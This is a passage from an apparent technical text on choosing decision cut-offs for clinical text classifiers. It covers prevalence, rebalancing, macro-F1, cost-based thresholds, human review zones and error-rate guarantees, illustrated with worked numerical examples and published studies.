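Large language models can show the same bias towards negative answers. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on whether an intensive care patient had a particular diagnosis. The models received a table of 448 values from the patient's first 24 hours, such as laboratory results and vital signs, but no clinical notes. Each model's stated confidence was used as the score. The equal-error cut-off, at which the share of positives missed equals the share of negatives wrongly flagged, was between 0.43 and 0.48 for every model.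 Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to this value raised recall by 10 to 15 percentage points. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a ROC-AUC of about 0.83, recall rose from 52% to 65%.

Moving the cut-off to raise recall also increases false positives, which recall does not measure. At an equal-error cut-off, a recall of 65% means that the model also accepts about 35% of the diagnoses that patients do not have, compared with about 15% in the main results, where GPT-4o simply answered yes or no. The reported recall is also lower than expected, since a classifier with bell-curve score distributions and a ROC-AUC of 0.83 would have a recall of about 75% at the equal-error point. Stated confidence tends to bunch at a few values, which may explain some of the difference. Still, shifting the cut-off by about 0.05 changed many decisions, so readers can learn little about what such a model could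 do from results at 0.5 alone.

### Class weighting and resampling

Rebalancing the training data can also leave a cut-off in the wrong place. Developers may repeat positive cases (oversampling), discard negative ones (undersampling) or make errors on positives count for more (class weighting). All three make the classifier behave as if positives were more common than they are, which raises its scores.

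If the true prevalence is 1% and a developer balances the training data so that half the cases are positive, the prior odds rise from 1/99 to 1, and the classifier learns odds that are 99 times too high for every note. A note with a true probability of 0.01 now scores 0.5. In the 1% example, a cut-off of 0.5 now flags 878 of the 1,000 positives but also about 12,100 negatives, and F1 falls from 0.32 to 0.13. ROC-AUC stays at 0.95 and the best F1 is still 0.42, but the team now has to set the cut-off at 0.96 to get it. Alternatively, the team could divide the odds by 99 to restore the original probabilities.

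That calculation assumes that rebalancing only shifts the scores. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, tested whether it also changes their order. They cite van den Goorbergh and colleagues, who found that rebalancing the data for logistic regression distorted the probabilities without improving the ranking. That study used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, so it could not show how much of the damage a better cut-off would undo. Chen, Su and colleagues chose each cut-off on validation data to maximise F1 and averaged the results over five training runs.

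Their text task was to find sentences that describe an adverse drug effect in published case reports. Of the 1,840 test sentences, 171 did so, a prevalence of 9.3%. These are the results for BERT:

| Training method | F1 | ROC-AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.743 | 0.970 | 0.800 |
| Undersampling | 0.720 | 0.960 | 0.727 |
| Oversampling | 0.780 | 0.953 | 0.783 |
| Class weighting | 0.758 | 0.971 | 0.810 |
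| Training directly for F1 | 0.781 | 0.900 | 0.737 |

Rebalancing did more than shift the scores, because otherwise tuning the cut-off would have made the rows nearly identical. The last row has the highest F1 and by far the lowest ROC-AUC. Training for F1 rewards a model for putting cases on the right side of one boundary, so the order of cases far from that boundary can get worse without penalty. A safety team that only needed yes-or-no labels might accept this trade-off, but it would probably hurt a team that wanted a prioritised reading list. The gains in F1 are also uncertain, since the standard deviation between runs on the original data was 0.030, almost as large as the improvement.

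None of the methods improved on the original data for a BiLSTM, an older and simpler network that the team trained from scratch. Undersampling lowered its F1 from 0.567 to 0.449. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which predicted deaths in intensive care from structured data, kept a ROC-AUC of 0.940 or 0.941 however the team changed the data, but its F1 fell from 0.678 to between 0.622 and 0.651. Its AUPRC also fell, so the ranking got worse near the top, where errors have little effect on ROC-AUC.

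On the drug-effect sentences, F1 stayed well below ROC-AUC even though the team had tuned the cut-offs. With the original data, BERT had an F1 of 0.743 and a ROC-AUC of 0.970, while the BiLSTM had 0.567 and 0.897. At a prevalence of 9.3%, the bell-curve model predicts a best F1 of about 0.76 for BERT and 0.54 for the BiLSTM, and both predictions differ from the observed F1 by no more than the variation between runs. The F1 scores are therefore about what rankings of this quality should produce at this prevalence, with no sign that poorly chosen cut-offs lowered them further. The same ranking quality would give a lower F1 in ordinary clinical notes, where sentences about drug reactions are probably rarer than in case reports.

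### Overconfidence, new settings and small tuning sets

Neural networks are often overconfident, meaning that their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose a network squares the true odds. Odds of 4 become 16, so a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.94, and a probability of 0.20 becomes 0.06. A probability of 0.50 has odds of 1, so it doesn't change. This kind of overconfidence changes no decisions at a cut-off of 0.5, so it can't explain a low F1 there.

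Overconfidence misleads a team that calculates its cut-off from the half-F1 rule. In the 1% example, the rule gives a cut-off of 0.21, but a score of 0.21 from the overconfident network corresponds to a true probability of 0.34. F1 at that cut-off is 0.39, compared with 0.42 at a cut-off of 0.07. The loss is small here, and searching for the best cut-off on validation data would avoid it.

A change in prevalence can lower F1 much more. Suppose a hospital develops the bell-curve classifier in a specialist clinic where 20% of notes are positive, chooses the best cut-off of 0.39, and then runs the classifier on all its notes, of which 1% are positive. The classifier still flags 78% of the positives. But for every 100,000 notes, it flags 779 positives and about 5,900 negatives, so F1 falls from 0.77 to 0.20.

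About 0.35 of that fall in F1 was unavoidable, because 0.42 is the highest F1 this ranking can achieve at 1% prevalence. The other 0.22 came from keeping the old cut-off. If positive notes look the same in both settings, and so do negative notes, the hospital can correct the scores by dividing their odds by about 25, the ratio of the old prior odds to the new. In practice the notes usually differ too, so the hospital would need to check the correction on local data. ROC-AUC would be 0.95 in both settings, so it would not show the fall.

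Tuning the cut-off on local data works only if the data contain enough positives. Lipton and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", in which the cut-off that does best on a small sample does so partly by luck. Their example is a classifier whose scores contain no information. The best policy for F1 is then to flag every case, which gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b) at prevalence b, or about 0.02 at 1%. But if the top-scoring case in the tuning data happens to be positive, flagging only that case gives perfect precision and can produce a higher F1 on those data. This can happen whenever the tuning set has fewer than (1 − b)/b² cases, which is 9,900 at a prevalence of 1% and 999,000 at 0.1%.

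At a prevalence of 1%, the top-ranked case is positive in only one of every 100 attempts, but other high cut-offs can also score well by chance. Lipton and colleagues simulated the search for the best cut-off 10,000 times at each prevalence, using a million cases each time. As the prevalence fell, the chosen cut-offs went from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing, although flagging everything was correct throughout. A useful classifier has a more clearly defined best cut-off, so it should be less affected.

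The breast-imaging study suggests that the problem also affects useful classifiers. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues chose a cut-off for each of their five models on a small validation set. Compared with a cut-off of 0.5, one model improved from 0.385 to 0.867 on the test data, another gained 0.005, and the other three lost between 0.020 and 0.034. With 53 test images, losses of that size amount to one or two extra errors. The results still show that tuning on a small sample helps mainly when the original cut-off is badly wrong.

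### One cut-off for many labels

A coding system has thousands of labels with very different prevalences, so a cut-off that suits one may be wrong for another. Suppose the bell-curve classifier handles two labels, with prevalences of 20% and 0.1%. With a shared cut-off of 0.39, F1 is 0.77 for the common label and 0.10 for the rare one. Giving the rare label its own cut-off of 0.10 doubles its F1 to 0.20 and raises macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.49.

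Micro-F1 would hardly change, because the common label accounts for nearly all the decisions. The half-F1 rule also applies to pooled decisions. If a coding system has calibrated probabilities and a best micro-F1 of 0.60, its best shared cut-off is 0.30, but a rare code with a best F1 of 0.16 would need a cut-off of 0.08. Tuning one cut-off for micro-F1 will therefore suppress many correct suggestions of rare codes.

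Separate cut-offs for each code are vulnerable to the winner's curse, in which the cut-off that scores best on the validation set may do so by chance. Most of the codes in Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman's data are so rare that a validation set would contain many of them once or not at all, and a cut-off chosen from one positive case is close to a guess.

In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) compare seven models on 50 common diagnosis codes, using an untuned cut-off of 0.5 for every model and code. They argue that tuning adds a choice that depends on each model's calibration, and that a shared cut-off makes the comparison more consistent. This seems backwards, because a fixed cut-off penalises a model for poor calibration even if its ranking is excellent. Tuning a single cut-off for each model would have carried little risk of overfitting, since there were 17,088 validation admissions and all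 the codes were common. Their model's macro-F1 of 0.712 may therefore understate what its ranking could achieve.

### How macro-F1 magnifies failure on rare labels

Macro-F1 is meant to weight all labels equally, but Lipton and colleagues argue that rare labels in effect get more weight because their F1 has more room to vary. They compare two labels with prevalences of 50% and 10%. Flagging every case gives an F1 of 0.67 for the common label and 0.18 for the rare one, for a macro-F1 of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the common label alone would raise macro-F1 to 0.59, compared with 0.84 for perfect predictions on the rare label alone.

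Tuning a separate cut-off for each label to maximize F1 can lead to absurd decisions. Lipton and colleagues trained a simple model to assign subject headings to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853. They compressed the word data to speed up training, and this probably removed the rare words that would have identified rare subjects. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916, at a cut-off of half that value, 0.458. For "Platypus", the model had almost no useful information. Its best F1 was about 0.0005, at a cut-off of about 0.0002, and the tuned system attached several such headings to more than a third of all test articles.

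Someone using the system for one label would notice the failure immediately, but it is not visible in an average over thousands of labels. Tuning for micro-F1 has the opposite effect on a rare label that the model can't recognise, because the score is then highest if the model never predicts that label. In a hospital, the first system would give coders many irrelevant suggestions, while the second would leave them to find such rare diagnoses themselves.

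Macro-F1 also depends on the choice of labels. Sved and Lu replaced three of the 50 most frequent codes in their data, including one for contact with COVID-19, because discharge notes gave little evidence for them and their F1 in early tests was near zero. If they had kept the three codes and each had scored zero, macro-F1 would have been about 0.67 instead of 0.71. The replacement is reasonable for a test of reading comprehension, but a hospital still has to assign those codes.

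### Diagnosis coding on MIMIC

Researchers usually test automated coding on MIMIC, the Boston hospital database. Results on MIMIC show the effect of rare codes, but the way F1 is calculated can easily exaggerate that effect. In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), Edin, Junge and colleagues retrained well-known models on the same data splits and tuned each model's decision boundary. They found that earlier studies had miscalculated macro-F1, and that correcting the calculation doubled the score.

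Several choices in calculating macro-F1 can have an effect of that size. If half the codes on a list never occur in the test data and the software gives each of them an F1 of 0, macro-F1 is half what it would be over the codes that do occur. The order of averaging can also change the result. If one code has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.18, so their average F1 is 0.18. Averaging precision and recall first, and then computing F1 from the two averages, gives 0.55. Two macro-F1 figures for the same list of codes are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same formula.

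Even after the correction, the models ranked codes much better than they assigned them. On about 8,000 ICD-10 codes, the best model in the comparison, PLM-ICD, had a ROC-AUC of 0.966 averaged over codes, a micro-F1 of 0.585 and a macro-F1 of 0.211. It assigned exactly the right set of codes to 0.4% of the summaries. Better average ranking did not guarantee better decisions either, since one of the older networks had a higher ROC-AUC than another (0.924 against 0.911) but a lower macro-F1 (0.106 against 0.160).

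Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, trained a model on records coded with both the ninth and tenth revisions of ICD to give it more examples of rare diseases. They tested it on the same roughly 8,000 frequent codes as Edin and colleagues, and then on all 26,000 codes in the data, about 70% of which appear fewer than ten times.

| Study | Codes | ROC-AUC, averaged over codes | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
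|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sved and Lu | 50 | 0.942 | 0.735 | 0.712 |
| Edin and colleagues (PLM-ICD) | about 8,000 | 0.966 | 0.585 | 0.211 |
| Liu and Nguyen | about 8,000 | 0.974 | 0.580 | 0.299 |
| Liu and Nguyen | about 26,000 | 0.974 | 0.571 | 0.112 |

The studies prepared their data differently, so small differences between their results mean little. But the model with the lowest ROC-AUC has by far the highest F1. It is also the only model with an untuned cut-off, and it predicted only common codes.

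The last two rows are the most informative because they describe the same system. Adding 18,000 rare codes left ROC-AUC at 0.974 and barely changed micro-F1, but macro-F1 fell by nearly two thirds. If the frequent codes did as well as before, the rare ones must have had an average F1 of about 0.03. Liu and Nguyen measured micro-F1 on the rare codes with a simpler version of the model and got 0.107 with the extra training data and 0.084 without it.

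Rarity alone accounts for much of the low F1. For a code that belongs to 10 summaries in 100,000, a classifier with bell-curve score distributions and a ROC-AUC of 0.974 reaches an F1 of only about 0.16 at its best cut-off. The actual F1 for rare codes is even lower, probably because a shared cut-off is too high for most of them and because a model can't learn much from fewer than ten examples. The bell-curve estimate is also least reliable for rare codes, since it depends on the extreme end of the distribution of negatives.

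Systems that generate codes directly provide a further check, because they have no explicit cut-off to misplace. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ICD Codes*, trained language models to generate an identifier for each code that applies to a summary, using identifiers that start the same way for codes with related meanings. On a list of 16,155 diagnosis codes, their best model had a micro-F1 of 0.595 and a macro-F1 of 0.122, close to the results of models that score every code. The point at which the model stops generating acts as a kind of hidden cut-off. But its precision (61%) and recall (58%) were nearly equal, so it was not obviously generating too many codes or too few, and the low macro-F1 seems to reflect the difficulty of rare codes more than the choice of threshold.

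## Setting cut-offs for automatic decisions and human review

Tuning a cut-off for F1 treats a missed crisis and a false alarm as equally bad. If a clinic can say how much worse one is than the other, it can calculate a cut-off that reflects the difference. If it can also weigh a reviewer's time against those errors, it can use the same calculation to decide which cases a person should read.

### From costs to a cut-off

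Let p be the calibrated probability that a message is a crisis, c_FN the cost of missing a crisis and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. The costs can stand for money, time or harm, provided they share a unit. Clearing the message costs p × c_FN on average, because it does damage only if the message is a crisis. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average. Flagging is at least as cheap when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

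If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 5, the cut-off is 5/55, or about 0.09. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 10 and 1 would give the same cut-off. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version in which correct decisions also have costs, and the cut-off depends on how much more each error costs than the correct decision.

The formula gives the right cut-off only if the probabilities are calibrated. Cerebral weighted one missed crisis as heavily as 20 false alarms, which would give a cut-off of 1/21, or about 0.048. This is well above the 0.01 that the team found by searching its data. Van Calster and colleagues report a similar gap for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. The usual weighting of errors implies a cut-off of 10%, but 6% gave the lowest expected loss among their 894 patients, as one would expect from a model that underestimates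 risk.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures the decisions made at a cut-off t that reflects the costs. For N cases,

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

The factor t / (1 − t) equals c_FP / c_FN, so it converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this to calculating profit when income and expenses are in different currencies. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 true cases per 100 patients with no false positives.

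Given 10,000 messages, of which 100 are crises, the bell-curve classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 finds 57 crises and raises 157 false alarms at a cut-off of 0.09. Each false alarm is weighted at a tenth of a detected crisis, so net benefit is (57 − 15.7) / 10,000, or 0.0041, compared with 0 for clearing every message and −0.089 for flagging every message. The classifier is therefore worth using at this weighting, which could not be determined from its ROC-AUC or its best F1 of 0.42.

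Other common ways of choosing a cut-off also imply a view about costs, often one that nobody holds. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the precision and the recall at several cut-offs. The paper lists the cut-off with the highest Youden index (recall plus specificity minus 1) as one option. Van Calster and colleagues object that this index gives recall and specificity equal weight, which implicitly puts the best cut-off at the prevalence. For the 10,000 messages, that means a cut-off of 0.01 and about 1,210 false alarms. The total cost would be 6,670, compared with 5,000 for clearing every message unread.

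A related objection to fixed recall targets is that they imply very different weights for the same missed case when prevalence changes. To reach 90% recall at 1% prevalence, the bell-curve classifier needs a cut-off of 0.0076, which makes sense only if a miss is as bad as 130 false alarms. At 20% prevalence, the same target implies that a miss is as bad as about 5 false alarms.

### Disagreement about the costs

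The method's weak point is estimating the harm of each kind of error. Doctors have used the same formula for decades to decide when to treat without a firm diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to calculate the treatment threshold for tuberculosis. Calculations based on illness and death usually put it at a probability of 2% to 3%, whereas most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%.

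In a survey of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis was 2.7%, while the intuitive one was 52.5%. The calculated threshold implies that leaving tuberculosis untreated is 36 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it, and the intuitive one implies that it is slightly less bad. Regret may explain part of the gap, since clinicians seem to mind a death caused by their own unnecessary treatment more than one caused by the disease. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%. It isn't obvious which threshold a hospital should use, because the calculation may leave out things that matter, or intuition may be a poor guide to rare harms.

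A decision curve helps with the disagreement by plotting net benefit over a range of cut-offs. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one throughout that range. A team can then go ahead without agreeing on one cut-off. If the curves cross within the range, the team still has to resolve the disagreement.

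### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose that a person can read a message at a cost of r and always decides correctly. Review is the cheapest of the three options when r is less than both p × c_FN, the cost of clearing, and (1 − p) × c_FP, the cost of flagging. The rule is therefore to

- clear the message if p ≤ r / c_FN,
- flag it if p ≥ 1 − r / c_FP,
- send it to review otherwise.

This is Chow's rule with unequal costs, which Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, sets out. The review zone is empty unless

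r < c_FN × c_FP / (c_FN + c_FP).

The right-hand side is the expected cost of a message at the single cut-off, where clearing and flagging have the same expected cost. This is the highest expected cost of any message, so if review costs more, no message is worth reviewing. With error costs of 50 and 5, the limit is 4.55. The review zone is narrower still if the reviewer makes mistakes.

Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to order a test. De Rooij and colleagues describe two probability thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor should rule the disease out without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. One study they cite asked clinicians about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis anywhere except the brain. For a stable inpatient, a rapid molecular test was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was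 between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable inpatient, the range was 0.08% to 23%, because delaying treatment is more dangerous. A text classifier's review range should likewise shift toward lower probabilities for patients who would be harmed more by a missed case.

*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) shows how to find both cut-offs from the ROC curve, without calibrated probabilities. Suppose a missed crisis costs 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, and 100 of 10,000 messages are crises. Lowering the bottom cut-off to admit another 1% of the non-crises sends 99 more of them to review. This is worthwhile if it also brings in about two more crises, since reviewing all 101 messages costs 101 and missing two crises costs 100. The team can keep lowering the cut-off until the added reviews cost more than the misses they prevent.

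Tortorella tested the method on diabetes diagnosis with seven sets of costs, and rejection was worthwhile in only three. This is because a correct automatic diagnosis earned a benefit, as much as 400 in one set, while a rejected case earned nothing and cost 12.5, even though the next test might well get it right. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure different outcomes from different baselines, and this looks like an example. If the second test were always correct and earned the same benefit, the condition for a review zone would hold in all seven sets. A hospital that defers a case to a competent reviewer hasn't lost the benefit of a correct decision, so it should not count that loss as a cost of review.

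### Ten thousand messages

Suppose that an automatic flag triggers an immediate phone call to the patient, so a false alarm has a penalty of 5, compared with 1 for having someone read a message and 50 for a miss. Chow's rule then clears messages that score 0.02 or less (1/50), flags those that score 0.80 or more (1 − 1/5) and sends the rest to a reviewer. The table compares this policy with others for the same 10,000 messages, using long-run average counts and assuming that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

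| Policy | Reviewed | Crises missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 0 | 79.2 | 8.4 | 4,000 |
| Cut-off of 0.21 (best F1) | 0 | 59.6 | 50.5 | 3,230 |
| Cut-off of 0.09 (lowest cost) | 0 | 43.0 | 156.7 | 2,930 |
| Review from 0.02 to 0.80 | 779 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 1,760 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Review reduces the cost from about 2,930 to about 1,760, although the model and its ranking are the same in both rows. The reviewer reads about 780 messages and finds 73 crises, or one in 11 messages, compared with one in 100 if the messages were picked at random. A best F1 of 0.42 means the classifier can't reliably separate crises from the messages that most resemble them. But it can still identify about 9,200 messages that are very unlikely to be crises, which accounts for most of the reduction in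 cost.

The upper cut-off barely lowers the total cost. Only nine messages score 0.80 or more, and having the reviewer read those too would raise the total by about 4. A clinic that is uneasy about a program calling patients without a human check could therefore give up automatic flags here.

The lower cut-off matters much more, and it depends on the weight given to a miss, which people will dispute. If a miss has a weight of 100, the cut-off falls to 0.01, the reviewer reads about 1,290 messages and the system misses 12 crises. If the weight is 25, the cut-off is 0.04, the reviewer reads 440 messages and the system misses 29 crises. With any of these weights, the system closes some messages about real crises before anyone reads them, and someone has to be willing to defend that.

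### Confidence gates around 0.5

Many systems use a simpler rule. They defer a case to review if the larger of the score p and 1 − p is below a confidence level such as 0.8. Otherwise, they predict "crisis" if p is at least 0.5. With a confidence level of 0.8, scores between 0.2 and 0.8 go to review. This is Chow's rule for the case where both types of error have the same cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the same band for a review cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1.

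When positives are rare, nearly all scores are low, and the gate treats a low score as a sign of confidence. Of the 10,000 messages, 9,904 score below 0.2, and the gate clears all of them. The reviewer reads only 87. The system misses 59 of the 100 crises, even though it decides 99.1% of messages itself with a selective risk of only 0.6%. The total cost is 3,020, higher than that of the best single cut-off with no reviewer.

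Raising the required confidence to 0.9 results in 191 reviews, 45 misses and a cost of about 2,430. At 0.98, the gate reviews scores between 0.02 and 0.98 and does as well as Chow's rule, because hardly any messages score above 0.80. So a symmetric gate can work on rare outcomes if its lower edge is in the right place. Required confidences of 0.8 and 0.9 are too lenient at these costs, though they sound strict. At 0.9, the gate clears a message with a 10% chance of being a crisis, even though the expected cost of clearing it is five times the cost of reading it.

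### Fixed cut-offs and fixed budgets

Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for each review and no limit on the number of reviews, but many clinics have a set number of reviewers. Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, describes an earlier model by Pietraszek for this, which minimises the loss from errors while capping the share of cases deferred. A team could also set a target for selective risk and automatically decide as many cases as possible within it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a fixed review penalty, a target for coverage and a target for selective risk all lead to the same kind of rule. The system decides a case automatically if the expected loss of its best decision is below some limit, and the three approaches differ only in how they set that limit.

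A selective risk target applies to the average accepted case, so the risk limit for a single case is usually higher than the target. In the 10,000-message example, the system clears messages with a crisis probability of up to 2%, but only 0.2% of the cleared messages are crises.

The rule also shows which messages to review when the reviewer can't read all the messages it selects, for example when there is time for only 300 of the 10,000. The expected cost of the best automatic decision is the smaller of 50p and 5(1 − p), which is highest at the single cut-off, 0.09. The reviewer should therefore read a message scoring 0.09 before one scoring 0.40, which the system can flag at an expected cost of 3. The total cost is lowest, at about 2,075, when the reviewer reads the 300 messages scoring between about 0.056 and 0.44. Reading the 300 highest-scoring messages and clearing the rest costs about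 2,120. The difference is small, and the second policy is easier to explain and involves no automatic flags.

Wu, Duan and Luo (2026), in *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, also distinguish between spending staff time on doubtful cases and on high-risk ones. They predicted which distance-learning students would withdraw from a course. Withholding low-confidence predictions lowered the error rate among the rest, while contacting a fixed share of the highest-risk students kept the workload constant. The two policies serve different purposes, since staff need to call a student who is almost certain to withdraw but don't need to review the prediction.

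Fixed cut-offs and fixed review budgets send different sets of messages to review when message volume or prevalence changes. In the table below, the clinic starts with cut-offs of 0.02 and 0.80 and about 780 reviews. Then either the number of messages doubles or prevalence rises from 1% to 3%. Under a fixed budget, the system still flags scores of 0.80 or more, and the reviewer reads the 780 highest-scoring messages below 0.80.

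| Change | Policy | Reviewed | Crises missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 messages | Same cut-offs | 1,560 | 39 of 200 | 3,510 |
| 20,000 messages | Same budget | 780 | 62 of 200 | 3,900 |
| 3% prevalence | Same cut-offs | 910 | 58 of 300 | 3,830 |
| 3% prevalence | Same budget | 780 | 67 of 300 | 4,130 |
| 3% prevalence | Same cut-offs, corrected scores | 1,790 | 27 of 300 | 3,170 |

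When volume doubles, fixed cut-offs give reviewers more to read, and they protect patients only if that reading gets done on time. A fixed budget keeps the workload the same, but the lowest score among the texts reviewed rises from 0.02 to about 0.046, and 23 more crises go unread. Because there is no visible sign of these misses, a clinic with a fixed budget should track that lowest score.

The rise in prevalence is harder to notice. With the same cut-offs, the number of crises triples but the reviewers' workload grows by only 17%, because most of what they read is false alarms. The scores are now too low, and the prior-odds correction multiplies the odds by about 3.1. Elkan proves that this correction is exact if only the prevalence has changed. Using the corrected scores more than doubles the number of reviews, but the extra reviews reduce the total cost. A team can make this correction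 only if it knows that prevalence has risen, which it can't learn from the model alone.

Some evaluation methods account for limited staff capacity. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, bases the cut-off on the number of alerts staff want to receive rather than on clinical preferences about errors. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints*, calculate the net benefit that remains once capacity runs out. In their example, a model guides intensive care admission in a hospital with three free beds, and the hospital can recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Overtime could similarly add capacity for text review. If an overtime review costs 2 instead of 1, it is still worthwhile for messages scoring between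 0.04 and 0.60.

### Bounding the error rate from a sample

All of these figures depend on the probabilities being right. If they were, the expected number of crises among the cleared messages would be the sum of their scores, and a team could estimate the errors without labels. Real scores are only approximately right, so a team that wants assurance about selective risk has to label a sample.

Suppose a team fixes its cut-offs, then draws 300 accepted cases at random and finds no errors. If the selective risk, meaning the true error rate among accepted cases, were u, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − u)^300. This chance is 5% when u = 0.0099, so the team can be 95% confident that selective risk is below about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that the method sets the limit too low in at most 5% of samples. If the sample contains errors, the limit is the value of u at which that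 many errors or fewer would occur 5% of the time. For example, three errors in 300 give an observed rate of 1% but an upper limit of 2.6%.

The 95% upper limit on the error rate holds for one cut-off, chosen before anyone looks at the labels. If the team tries 20 cut-offs on the same sample and keeps the most attractive one that passes, each has up to a 5% chance of a misleading limit, and those chances can add up to 100%. The simplest correction is to allow each cut-off a chance of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. A sample of 300 cases with no errors then gives a limit of 2.0%, and the team needs about 600 such cases to reach 1%. The team can avoid needing a larger sample for this correction by choosing the cut-off on one set of cases and calculating the limit on another. It can also test the cut-offs in an order fixed in advance, from the most cautious to the least, and keep the last one before the first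 failure.

For rare outcomes, the larger problem is that the error rate can be low even when the system misses many crises. If 1% of messages are crises, clearing every message gives an error rate of only 1%, so a guarantee at that level is almost no evidence that the system finds crises. In the 10,000-message example, the system misses one crisis in five, yet only 0.2% of the cleared messages are crises, and a sample of 300 cleared messages would contain none about half the time.

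To put an upper bound on the share of crises that the system wrongly clears, a team has to sample crises. If the system missed none in a sample of 300, that would show that it misses fewer than 1% of crises. At 1% prevalence, finding 300 crises without the classifier's help means labelling about 30,000 messages. Collecting only crises that the system has already flagged would take less labelling, but it couldn't measure the miss rate because the sample would contain no misses.

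### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses the cut-off and provides the guarantee in one step. It needs a loss that can't fall as the cut-off becomes less cautious. The miss rate among crises qualifies, because raising the lower cut-off never reduces the number of crises the system clears. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, doesn't qualify, because accepting more easy cases can lower it. A team could instead control the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong.

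Suppose that a team has 99 labelled crises and wants to miss no more than 10%. It picks the highest lower cut-off for which

(misses in the sample + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 0.10,

so it allows 9 misses among the 99. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next crisis as if it were a miss. The method guarantees that, averaged over possible samples and future crises, the chance of missing a crisis is at most 10%.

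A guarantee that holds only on average across samples is weaker than the binomial guarantee. The team has only one sample, and in about 46% of such samples the chosen cut-off would have a true miss rate above 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, the team could allow only 4 misses among the 99 cases, which would require a lower cut-off and more review. The average guarantee may be acceptable for a company that recalibrates its system every month at many sites, but a single clinic that sets its cut-off once has more reason to want the binomial guarantee.

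Conformal prediction, an older related method, gives each case a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* that this has little practical value for yes-or-no questions, because the set for an uncertain case contains both answers. That is true when the program must answer alone, but when a reviewer is available, a set with both answers can signal that the case should be deferred. The chosen probability must still hold for crisis messages separately, not just on average over all messages.

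The binomial limit and both conformal methods make no assumption about how good the model is, but they assume that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones and that cases are independent, or at least interchangeable in order. Messages from the same patient are not independent, so twenty of them carry less information than twenty from different patients. If prevalence rises from 1% to 3% and nothing else changes, the share of crises among the cleared messages triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%, and a limit calculated beforehand may no longer hold. The share of crises that the system misses stays at 19.5%, so a limit on that share would still hold. Neither limit would be reliable if the way patients describe a crisis changed.

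## Confidence scores and how well they rank errors

A guarantee on the error rate holds even when the confidence score is bad, but the system then has to withhold more cases to meet it. Abstention helps only if the withheld cases have a higher error rate than the rest, so the confidence score needs to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. A classifier can have an excellent ROC-AUC for the label and still rank its errors badly.

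### A perfect label ranking with badly ranked errors

Suppose a classifier gives each of ten notes a score p for an adverse drug reaction and predicts a reaction when p is 0.5 or above. Its confidence is p for a positive prediction and 1 − p for a negative one. The table lists these invented notes from highest to lowest confidence.

| Confidence | Score | Reaction? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
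| 0.98 | 0.98 | yes | correct |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | yes | correct |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | yes | correct |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | no | wrong |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | no | wrong |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | no | correct |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | no | correct |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | no | correct |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | no | correct |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | no | correct |

The three notes with a reaction have the three highest scores, so ROC-AUC for the label is 1. But the two false alarms have higher confidence than all five correct negative predictions. ROC-AUC for ranking errors is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction in which the correct one has the higher confidence. This is true of only 6 of the 16 pairs, which gives 0.375, worse than the 0.5 expected from random confidence scores. If the clinic withholds the five least confident predictions, the error rate among those it keeps rises from 20% to 40%.

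The cause here is a misplaced cut-off, which rebalanced training data could easily produce. Confidence measures distance from 0.5, but the true boundary is near 0.92. Dividing the odds by 12 would make all ten decisions correct.

### Scores from the class probabilities

The cheapest confidence scores use only the probabilities p_c that the classifier gives to each class c:

- highest class probability: max p_c
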